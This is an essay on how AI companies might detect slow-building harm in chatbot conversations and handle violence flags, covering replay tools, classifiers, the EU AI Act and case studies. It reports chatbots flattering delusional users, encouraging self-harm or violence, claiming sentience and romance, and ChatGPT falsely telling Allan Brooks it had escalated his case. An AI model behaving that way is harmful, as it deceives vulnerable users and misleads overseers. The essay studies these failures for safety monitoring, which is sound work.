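Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or face, so it doesn't apply to classifiers that analyze text. The Commission also interprets the exceptions narrowly, so an employer can't, for example, justify general stress monitoring as a safety measure.

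According to the guidelines, a call centre may use software to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. When an assistant transfers a call to an employee, a replay tool may therefore keep scoring the customer but has to leave out the employee. This is much easier if the tool records each speaker on a separate channel. A company also can't normally attach voice-based emotion scores to conversations between its own staff and an internal assistant.

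Since August 2026, the Act has required organisations that legally use emotion recognition from biometric data to tell people about it, with an exception for some lawful uses against crime. The pharmacy would have to tell callers that software estimates emotions from their voices. Announcing that it records calls wouldn't be enough.

### How to display a score

A replay tool should plot emotion scores as a line over the conversation, with a button at each point that plays that turn and the few before it. Because people judge changes better than isolated moments, the tool could also mark where a user's score differs from their earlier scores. This would help with people who always speak loudly or in a flat voice, though it would miss someone who was distressed from the start.

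The label "May sound frustrated" describes the score better than "Frustrated: 80%", which looks like a measurement of the user. The tool should show whether the score came from sound or text and which model version produced it. A low score on a one-word turn would suggest that the user was calm, so the tool should display "too short to score" unless the company has shown that its software works on such turns.

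As with safety flags, the tool should hide the score until reviewers have recorded their own impression. Comparing the score with that impression lets the company keep checking the software and notice early if a new version does worse. A low score should never be the only reason to close a case. The company should delete the scores no later than the recording, because nobody can check them without the audio.

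## Can message-by-message flags reveal harm that builds over weeks?

A safety flag or an emotion score usually describes a single message. That is enough when a user writes that they want to die, but it may not be when a chatbot agrees with a slightly odd idea on Monday and a slightly odder one on Tuesday. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* describes "delusional spirals" in which a person presents an unusual, grandiose or paranoid idea, the model affirms it and sometimes helps elaborate it, and the conversation escalates because the model doesn't push back as a friend would. A reviewer could find little wrong with almost any one of these messages on its own.

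### A million words with ChatGPT

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged him throughout and urged him to warn government agencies about weaknesses he had supposedly found in the internet. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Brooks went without food and sleep to keep chatting. Google's Gemini eventually helped him see that the discovery was false.

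In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, analysed Brooks's transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. He applied some of the classifiers from OpenAI's study with MIT. According to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique.

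Message-level flags can therefore pick up this kind of harm, at least in hindsight. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the problem but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The percentages would be more informative alongside the rates for ChatGPT's ordinary conversations that month. If the same classifiers also found unwavering agreement in most of those, the 85% would reflect the model's usual behavior and would not have singled out Brooks.

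The amount of use might have identified him without any classifier. Nolan puts the conversation at 300 hours and the episode at around three weeks, or about 14 hours a day.

When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it was escalating the matter, that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag, and that it had triggered another one manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it said the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". These claims were invented; OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether automatic systems had flagged anything. Adler had found the claims so convincing that he wondered whether OpenAI had added these abilities since he left the company.

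A flag should come from a program outside the model, and a replay tool should show it as an event in the log. Otherwise, a hurried reviewer, or a model that sees only the transcript, might treat "I have escalated this" as evidence that someone was told. When an assistant's message includes a claim to have reported, booked or sent something, a company could also have software look for a matching event and flag the message if there isn't one.

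Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the information it stored about him. He objected, and the next reply was a general message about chatbots' mistakes. He wrote again with files of excerpts, but after several emails he still had no sign that anyone had read them. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress and begun to encourage breaks during long sessions.

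Those changes don't help a support worker who can't see what the safety systems have detected. If the worker's screen had shown 14 hours of use a day and thousands of flagged replies, the complaint would have been hard to mistake for a question about settings. Totals and a button for passing the case to a safety investigator would have been enough, without the worker having to read the chats.

### 391,562 messages from 19 users

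*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, many of them from a support group. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The research team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, or labels, for what a user or chatbot might do, such as a user expressing isolation or a chatbot endorsing a delusion.

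A language model then applied the codes. For each code, it read the target message and the three before it, quoted any words that fitted the definition, and scored the match from 0 (none) to 10 (perfect). Most codes required a score of at least 7 to count as a match, but the researchers set the cutoff at 9 for codes about suicide and violence and a few others, to reduce false alarms. The model could use the three earlier messages only to clarify the target message, so it could not label a message as the latest step in something that had begun two weeks before.

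To check the labels, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, 10 that the model had marked as matches and 10 chosen at random, and had three people judge each one. Agreement among the three was moderate to substantial (kappa = 0.613). The model agreed with their majority judgment on 77.9% of the messages (kappa = 0.566).

These totals don't show the model's many false alarms. Among the 280 random messages, the model found 49 matches, and people agreed with only 19. It also did very badly on some codes. Its kappa with people was only 0.08 on the code for chatbots that misrepresent their abilities, as ChatGPT did when it told Brooks that it had escalated his case. The researchers recommend using their tool only to produce broad statistics or to select messages for people to check.

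They followed this advice for the most sensitive codes, and two of them read every message the model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 labels for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). They did not read all the messages the model had left unlabelled and note that people may use euphemisms for suicide, so the true numbers could be higher.

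Even so, the confirmed messages make up only about one in 2,600 of the total. The chatbots were sycophantic (flattering or too quick to agree with the user) in more than 70% of their messages, and more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. For most of the time covered by these histories, a review queue based on crisis flags would have been empty, while one based on sycophancy would have received most of the chatbots' messages. With either queue, a reviewer would have had trouble seeing when a conversation about physics or a screenplay had become harmful.

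The crisis flags would still have been useful, because the chatbots often responded badly. One of the 19 users died by suicide. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. They responded worse to violent thoughts, discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraging or facilitating it in 33.3%.

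### Romance, sentience and long conversations

All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient to some degree, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. On average, conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They also continued for longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

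The calculation shows little more than that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. It compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations, so a longer remainder just means a longer conversation. For example, a message halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50 messages after it, while one halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100. The calculation therefore can't establish that romantic replies keep people talking.

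Romantic messages and longer conversations could go together for several reasons. Romantic replies may hold people's attention. Someone already attached to the chatbot would also both write more romantic messages and stay longer. Or the chatbot's safeguards may weaken as a conversation grows, making long conversations more romantic. A company could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning some users a version that declines romantic talk and comparing how long the two groups stay.

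The same uncertainty applies to whether the chatbots caused the delusions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) contrasts two accounts. In one, user and chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs in a loop. In the other, the user's beliefs would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot said. A reply that encourages a delusion doesn't show which account is right, especially since contradicting a deluded person often doesn't change their beliefs.

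The logs from these 19 users aren't enough to answer this question, because the users came forward after being harmed and the study has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. Unharmed heavy users might receive nearly as much flattery. The most common form of sycophancy in the logs was a summary of what the user had just said, which made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages and also occurs in many harmless conversations. One person's history supplied 31% of all messages, so the totals depend heavily on that person. The researchers had only text and a few personal details, with no diagnoses or records of how the users slept or behaved at home.

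### How much history a detector needs

A later study gives better evidence that the earlier conversation affects what a chatbot does next. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the users on newer models, one reply at a time, as OpenAI does with recorded ChatGPT conversations.

The newer models endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots, but part of the improvement comes from the choice of conversations. The researchers had picked stretches with bad replies, so even a second attempt by GPT-4o looked better. Its rate of delusional behaviour was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, about two-thirds of which came from that model. GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is still a large improvement on 50.3%. But the newer models weren't better in every respect, and some of the tested models now have successors.

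Moore and colleagues then added earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 more messages, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so some of the rise may come from a different mix of cases. But in a separate analysis that controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved badly, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and that of romantic or friendly attachment by about six. An engineer who re-runs a flagged reply with only the last few turns may therefore get a harmless answer and wrongly conclude that the fault is gone.

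Detectors can also read more of the history. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes an evaluator that judges every message in light of the whole conversation so far. The amount of reading grows quickly, reaching n(n + 1) ÷ 2 messages in total for a conversation of n messages. For the longest conversation among the 19 users, which had 5,067 messages, the evaluator would read about 12.8 million messages. A model that reads each message with the three before it would read about 20,000. Storing parts of the earlier computation would reduce the work, but reading the conversation once at the end of each session is simpler.

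*Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, includes a check of whole sessions that the suicide-risk detector had not flagged. A model receives each complete session, along with summaries of earlier ones, and decides whether the session as a whole should have been flagged. It is told to consider how the session starts, develops and ends. This is a good way to find cases in which no single message was explicit enough to be flagged. However, the model must treat earlier sessions only as background, so it could still miss a series in which each session is slightly worse than the last.

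Judging whole conversations also avoids disputes about when a risk began. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that its safety system matched human annotators almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained risk, but less well on the turn where the risk began. A replay tool should therefore highlight a stretch of conversation, because marking a single message would suggest more precision than the system has.

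Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted their 810 simulated conversations by how the chatbots' concerning behaviour developed. In some it stayed low, in some it rose gradually, in some it jumped after the first turn and stayed high, and in others it rose and then fell. A conversation that recovered and one that was still getting worse could have the same average score, so the pattern of change also matters. These were single conversations with simulated users, so nobody knows whether the same four patterns would appear over several weeks of real use.

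In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue for keeping message-level flags but using them differently. They point out that affectionate or flattering language may be harmless once but harmful if it continues, depending on the person. Their detectors therefore label only the chatbot's replies, for eight kinds of behaviour, and aren't meant to determine whether a user has been harmed. These behaviours include claiming to be conscious, asking the user to stay because the chatbot needs them, and presenting itself as better than human company. The company can then add up the labels over time. It also doesn't have to label the user's messages, which are usually more sensitive than the chatbot's replies.

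On test replies, a low-compute classifier backed by a language model had an average precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.76. On WildChat, the classifier reduced calls to the language model by 97.1%. These results are promising, but the test replies came from artificial conversations and only one person labelled them. The detectors were weakest on claims of emotion, which they often flagged in real conversations.

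When Akpinar and colleagues ran the detectors on the conversations from *DelusionEval*, the flags appeared together and in neighbouring turns far more often than they would by chance, partly because the conversations had been chosen for bad behaviour. Because of this clustering, ten flags in one evening are not ten independent warnings, and they may all come from one short story in which a robot becomes conscious. Ten flags spread over ten days would give a reviewer more reason to look. Fiction is not always safe, though. One of the 19 users began by writing stories with the chatbot and ended up believing it was a sentient version of a character.

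### A three-week history on one screen

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot for help with a family tree and gradually comes to believe that the dates in old parish registers contain a coded warning. A reviewer's screen could summarise the three weeks like this (the figures are invented):

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 6 | 15 | 24 |
| Hours of active use | 4 | 19 | 52 |
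| Share of use between midnight and 5 a.m. | 0% | 21% | 38% |
| Assistant's messages | 80 | 400 | 1,100 |
| Messages flagged for endorsing an implausible belief | 2 (2.5%) | 60 (15%) | 385 (35%) |
| Sessions that mention the code | 1 | 9 | 23 |
| Flags for suicide or violence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Based on the last row, this user would not be placed in a crisis queue, but the other rows show someone who may be losing sleep over an idea that the assistant increasingly supports. The table gives both the number and share of flags because heavier use produces more flags even if the assistant's behaviour stays the same. At the first week's rate of 2.5%, the third week's 1,100 messages would have had about 28 flags instead of 385.

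Hours of use should count only the time a user spends reading or writing, since people leave chat windows open. Times of day must be in the user's own time zone. Many servers record times in UTC, and unless the tool converts them, an afternoon in Vancouver will look like the middle of the night. The study of 19 users lists no time span for eight of them, whose logs came as PDF or Word files, but a company that runs a chatbot has its own timestamps.

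An alarm that waits for one very bad day will react late to a gradual change. Factories have long used a simple alternative called a cumulative sum, which adds up small excesses from day to day:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's percentage of flagged messages − allowance).

Suppose the allowance is 5, the total is 0 after the first week, and the flagged share over the next four days is 6%, 9%, 12% and 15%. Adding each day's share minus the allowance brings the total to 1, 5, 12 and then 22. With an alarm level of 20, the tool would alert a reviewer on day 11, while an alarm set at a daily share of 30% would not go off until some time in the third week. On days with few messages, the percentage is unreliable, so the tool should wait until it has more.

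Once the reviewer opens the history, the next thing to establish is where the idea came from. The tool could list the first appearance of each step, with a link to the passage:

- Day 2: the user asks why two baptism dates differ by a day.
- Day 5: the assistant suggests that the difference may be deliberate.
- Day 6: the user asks whether the dates could be a code.
- Day 9: the assistant offers to decode them.
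- Day 13: the user's cousin blames a careless clerk, and the assistant explains why the cousin is wrong.
- Day 19: the user plans to resign from work to finish the decoding.

The assistant suggested a hidden intention the day before the user first used the word "code". A keyword search for "code" would miss that message and make the user appear to be the source of the idea, so reviewers need to search by meaning, and a person should read the surrounding messages. If the assistant introduced the idea, engineers should look for the same fault in other users' conversations. Even if the user introduced it, the assistant's reply to the cousin is a fault, because it dismissed the one person who offered an ordinary explanation.

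The list can mislead if the tool shows only one version of the conversation. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, with a new branch each time the user edits a message or asks for another reply. The study of the 19 users had to follow a single branch through each tree. If a user rejected four sensible replies on day 5 and kept the fifth, that branch would show only the fifth, and the assistant would seem to have misled the user on its first try. The replay tool should therefore show how many other replies there were and let the reviewer open them.

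Nobody has shown how well such a screen would separate people in trouble from people who simply use chatbots a lot. A nurse on night shifts or a novelist with a deadline could have similar hours of use, and OpenAI found few emotional cues in the conversations of most heavy users of its voice mode. Comparing users with their own earlier weeks would help rule out the nurse but not the novelist. Since harmful spirals are probably rare, most alerts may be false even if the screen is fairly accurate. A company could estimate how many are false by testing the screen on consenting heavy users and asking them, and perhaps someone close to them, how they are.

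The screen also depends on linking a person's sessions, which creates a sensitive profile and fails if the user has a second account or uses temporary chats. The idea about the registers may have come from a video or another company's chatbot. If the hours drop to zero in week four, the user may have recovered, switched to a different product or gone into hospital.

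## Do reviewers who see the record make the right decision in time?

A reviewer who sees all three weeks of the family-tree conversation on one screen still has to decide whether to leave the user alone, end the conversation, ban the account, alert a relative or call the police. Any of these can be a mistake, and even the right choice may come too late.

A conversation also reaches a reviewer only if the company is looking for that kind of problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that when ChatGPT began flattering people heavily that spring, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. If the figures in the Raine lawsuit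 are right, OpenAI's software was scoring Adam Raine's messages for self-harm at the same time.

One of the first warnings came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few senior staff to look into it. OpenAI has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, but a list of known dangers will always be incomplete. A company should therefore also review its support inbox for safety problems. Had OpenAI done so, support might not have answered Allan Brooks with advice about his settings.

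### From the flag to the decision

In April 2026, OpenAI described how it handles potential violence. When software flags a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it a low priority, find a violation or pass it on. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, which includes rating the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI bans users who break its rules on violence, allows them to appeal, and notifies the police if it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to other people.

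Software will soon make some of these decisions without a reviewer. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. This is faster than any review queue, and a mistake harms the user much less than a visit from the police would.

People at each step need different facts:

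| Step | Decision | Facts needed | Likely mistake without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | Which case to open first | Time since the message, any date the user mentioned, earlier flags | An urgent case waits behind harmless ones |
| First reader | Dismiss the case or pass it on | Several turns on either side of the flag, signs of fiction or role-play | A plan looks like a story, or a story looks like a plan |
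| Specialist | How serious the danger is, and how soon | Earlier chats, other accounts, any mention of a target or weapon | A pattern looks like a single outburst |
| Final decision | Ignore, warn, ban or report | The referral rule, and who could reach the person | A ban closes the account while the danger remains |

Fiction is difficult to distinguish from a real plan in one passage, because a novelist and a person with a plan can write the same scene. It helps to know how the story began, whether its people and places are invented, and whether the user leaves the story to ask about a real person or date. A replay tool could list those moments with links, like the list of steps in the family-tree case. The reviewer would still have to read them, because a user can call a real plan a story.

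Earlier chats take longer to read than anything else on the list. OpenAI has developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT respond to risks that become clear only over time. For now they cover self-harm and harm to others. Similar summaries could save a specialist hours, provided that every sentence links to the message it is based on. If a summary describes a joke as a threat, everyone who relies on it will make the same mistake.

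### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local school, injured 27 other people and killed herself.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that a user described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. OpenAI flagged the chats, and about a dozen employees discussed telling the Canadian police. Management decided against it, and the company banned her account instead. OpenAI later admitted that she had opened another.

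The contents of the chats remained private until September 2026, when the magazine Mother Jones published an investigation, which Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*. Van Rootselaar had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months, and appears to have treated it as a close confidant in the weeks before the attack. If the ban on the first account held, those last conversations must have been on another. Anyone reviewing the case would want to know whether that account was also flagged, and whether reviewers were shown any link between it and the first account, which had worried a dozen people.

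A ban can make the next reviewer's job harder. If the user opens a new account, it lacks the history that made them look dangerous, so its first flag looks like a first offence. In its April policy, OpenAI promises to ban a user's other accounts and to take steps to detect new ones. To do that, it has to keep some identifying details of banned users. Supporters of strict limits on records should accept this exception, because without it a ban for violence achieves very little.

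Management's decision in 2025 probably depended on how soon an attack seemed likely. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published that August, says the company may refer a case to the police if reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Someone who describes violent scenarios without naming a day does not clearly meet that standard. The attack came about eight months after the chats, so management may have applied the rule correctly. In that case the rule was at fault, because it provided no option between banning the user and making an emergency referral to the police.

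The April 2026 policy allows for users who never state a target, means or timing, but it still requires an imminent and credible risk. It's unclear whether the June chats would lead to a report under the new wording. OpenAI could test this by giving old cases to reviewers who don't know the outcomes.

Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, called the decision not to report "very disturbing" and summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa, according to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?* By late September, OpenAI faced 37 lawsuits from affected families and one from British Columbia, which alleges that the company could have prevented the killings. The flag and the debate show that OpenAI had a warning, but whether a report would have prevented the attack depends on what the police could have done with it in the summer of 2025.

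### Judging a case when the ending is known

Anyone who reads the June chats today knows what happened the following February, and can't read them as the staff did. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People tended to rate the outcome they had been told as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

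Hindsight bias doesn't entirely excuse OpenAI, because about a dozen employees discussed calling the police about the chats before anyone had been hurt. But outsiders would also need to know how often staff had such discussions to judge how strong the warning was. If the killer was the only user they discussed that summer, management ignored an excellent warning, but the warning was much weaker if they discussed 300 users and the other 299 harmed nobody.

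A study of a very different problem suggests how a company could review such decisions more fairly. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied when an AI assistant should add a useful fact to a group chat. They had 89 people hold 35 typed conversations about research topics or travel and event plans. Afterwards, the participants wrote messages that could have helped their group and marked the best turn and a range of acceptable turns for each message.

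The researchers then asked 15 AI models to choose a turn for each message. When the models could read the whole conversation, their choice matched at least one participant's ideal turn 57.8% of the time. This fell to 19.0% when they had to decide at each turn before seeing the next. Showing them the next five turns raised it only to 22.4%. People who had not taken part in the conversations matched an ideal turn 23.7% of the time when they also chose turn by turn.

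The models and the people both tended to act too early. The models placed 46.4% of their messages before any participant would have accepted them, and the people placed 39.7% of theirs that early. Only 1.0% of the models' choices were too late for every participant.

A safety team can't use these numbers to estimate how often its reviewers will be wrong, because a badly timed hotel price is a trivial mistake. The participants also chose their ideal turns while looking at the full transcript, so the correct answers contain some hindsight. No outsiders judged the whole transcript, so the study measures how much knowing the rest of the conversation helps the models, but not how much it helps outside reviewers. Still, a drop of almost 39 percentage points on the same conversations is a good reason to distrust a review that starts from the complete log.

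A replay tool could use the same design, showing a past case one turn at a time with only the flags, earlier chats and referral rule that the staff had at that moment. After each turn, the reviewer would choose whether to wait, pass the case on, ban the user or call the police, and the tool would save the answer before showing the next turn. A decision to call the police should be final, as a decision to speak was in the group-chat study, because nobody can take back a police report. A reviewer who waits should be able to decide again after the next turn. The replay is possible only if the event log recorded when each flag appeared and when each person opened the case.

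Reviewers should also receive conversations that began in a similar way and ended harmlessly, without knowing which is which. In an invented example, 40 reviewers read a fatal case up to the day when staff decided not to report it. Of the 20 who know the ending, 18 would have reported the user to the police. Of the 20 who don't, 6 would have reported that user, and 5 would have reported another user who never hurt anyone. The record gave almost no basis for telling the two users apart, so it would be unfair to blame the original reviewer. If instead 16 of the 20 who don't know the ending would have reported the dangerous user and only 2 the harmless one, the original decision looks like a mistake that most colleagues would have avoided.

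Reviewers will recognise a case that has been in the news, so a company should use this method mainly for cases that few people have heard of. Reviewers also expect danger in a test and may report more readily than they would in their ordinary work. Comparing the fatal case with harmless ones partly corrects for this, because an over-anxious reviewer will report the harmless ones too.

### The hours between message and report

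Companies publish very little about how long their decisions take. Brinsa (2026) gives some of the times for two reports by Anthropic in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a blog post based on news accounts of police documents.

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, about 90 hours later, and banned the account. The man told the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested or charged him.

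A spokesperson for Anthropic described this as the safeguards process "working as intended". But almost four days is slow for a threat with a named target and a weapon, unless reviewers had good reason to think the man wouldn't act soon. The two published times don't show what caused the delay. The message may have waited in a queue all weekend, or reviewers may have opened it on Friday evening and spent three days deciding. Hiring weekend staff would shorten a wait in the queue but do little if managers caused the delay.

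The other case began about six weeks later, when a woman in Florida told Claude at 5:10 on a Saturday morning that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers read them, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary. The published account doesn't say when Anthropic contacted the police, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers acted on the first message or only after the second.

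*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes how OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, and the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Investigators allege that he spent two months telling ChatGPT how he meant to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. Police arrested him one day before the day he allegedly intended to kill the boy, according to Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho*. If the allegation is true, another day's delay at any of these organisations could have been fatal.

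Even a slight shortage of staff can cause a delay that long. Suppose a team can read 600 conversations a day and receives 660. After ten days, 600 are waiting, so a new case waits a day if reviewers take them in order. After 30 days, the wait is three days. Sorting by urgency lets reviewers see the cases that software flags as urgent sooner, but they may never reach those ranked at the bottom, such as the photograph in the Raine case.

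The log should record when the user sent the message, when software flagged it, when a reviewer first opened it, when they passed it on, and when someone decided and acted. A company can then see which step is slow and set a time limit for each. It could also send an automatic reminder to a second person when a case passes its limit, which would take almost no work to set up.

### The people who read the chats

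In an August 2025 post, OpenAI describes the people who review threats against others as "a small team". The Pulitzer Center reports on an overstretched group with millions of messages to review. One member, Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living, and the Florida woman's explanation suggests that this was close to the truth.

These reviewers do a different job from the contractors Cox wrote about, who rate ChatGPT's replies and don't decide what happens to a user.

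Reading disturbing text all day can harm people. Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health* summarises a Time investigation into Sama, an outsourcing company whose employees labelled toxic text for OpenAI, some for as little as $2 an hour. They were helping to build a filter, so nobody's immediate safety depended on their decisions. A reviewer of live cases reads similar material and also has to decide whether a stranger is in danger, sometimes after it is too late to help.

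A replay tool can reduce the strain on reviewers a little by showing a short summary before the full text, keeping images blurred and sound off until the reviewer wants them, and dividing the worst cases among the team. Dividing them conflicts with the privacy rule that as few people as possible should read such chats, but a company with only three or four authorised readers will probably exhaust them.

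Tired reviewers may also make worse decisions. A company that already mixes test cases into the queue to measure the effect of flags could compare how reviewers handle those cases in the first and last hours of a shift. If reviewers dismiss more of the dangerous cases towards the end, shorter shifts would protect users as well as staff.

### When to call the police

People who want companies to report more readily argue that attackers often give warning. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s Really Weird Week Just Got Even Worse* (2026) quotes the journalist Mark Follman, who has written that attackers spiral into crisis and that their plans "can be detected, explained, and potentially prevented". Tumbler Ridge is a painful example. More reporting can lead to needless and unpleasant police visits, but these do less harm than a missed attack, which can kill several people.

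Opponents reply that chatbot conversations are a poor guide to what people will do. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2026) points out that people use chatbots to try out "ideas, personas, fantasies and confessions". Fear of being reported, like fear of human readers, may also stop people from confiding in a chatbot that might have talked them out of something. A report can also have serious consequences for the person reported. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody before a court released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt.

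A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the chance that a user will carry out an attack, B the harm that a report would be expected to prevent if the user is dangerous, and C the harm that police contact does to a harmless user. Reporting does more good than harm if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C).

If B is 99 times C, the company should report anyone with more than a 1% chance of attacking. About 99 in 100 users just above that threshold would be harmless. But B depends on what the police can do. If a report has a one in ten chance of preventing the attack, B falls to 9.9 times C, and the threshold rises to about 9%. This dependence on the police is the best argument for requiring an imminent threat, since they can more easily act on a plan for Saturday than on a violent fantasy with no date. No reviewer can estimate a user's chance of attacking to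 within a few percentage points, so the formula is more useful for writing a rule than for deciding a case.

It also suggests looking for responses with a smaller C. A company could ask an outside expert for a second opinion, contact a parent or someone the user has chosen, or keep a worrying account open under close review instead of banning it. Constantin reports that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. Keeping an account open is risky because the chatbot may go on giving bad replies, but doing so might have kept Van Rootselaar's conversations in one place.

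If a company calls the police, it should hand over both sides of the conversation. The farmer's lawyer says that OpenAI gave police only his client's messages. If so, investigators couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had introduced an idea, treated it as a story or tried to discourage it. Experts in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also say the full context is needed. The company should also include times and any edited or regenerated replies.

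OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September, or about two a day. It said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to reports of two cases, the Brazilian one and a cyberstalking case in Florida. Rijo notes that the company didn't say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Two examples can't show whether the other referrals were justified. The total could just as easily come from a cautious company that reports only clear threats as from one that is overwhelmed and misses most of them.

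Other companies explain even less. Brinsa describes a study by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno of what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta publish about users who seek help with violence. They found clear rules for users but very little about who in the company handles a case. When asked, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 answered that threats go automatically to human moderators for real-time review, but the English terms for a preview of the service state that the operator isn't required to review anything. Like ChatGPT's promises to Brooks, that answer could lead a frightened user to believe that someone was already dealing with the problem.

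OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing particular figures. The most useful would be the time from a message to its referral to police, what the police found, and how many cases reviewers escalated but the company decided not to refer. The last figure would let outsiders judge whether debates like the one over Van Rootselaar are rare or number in the hundreds.
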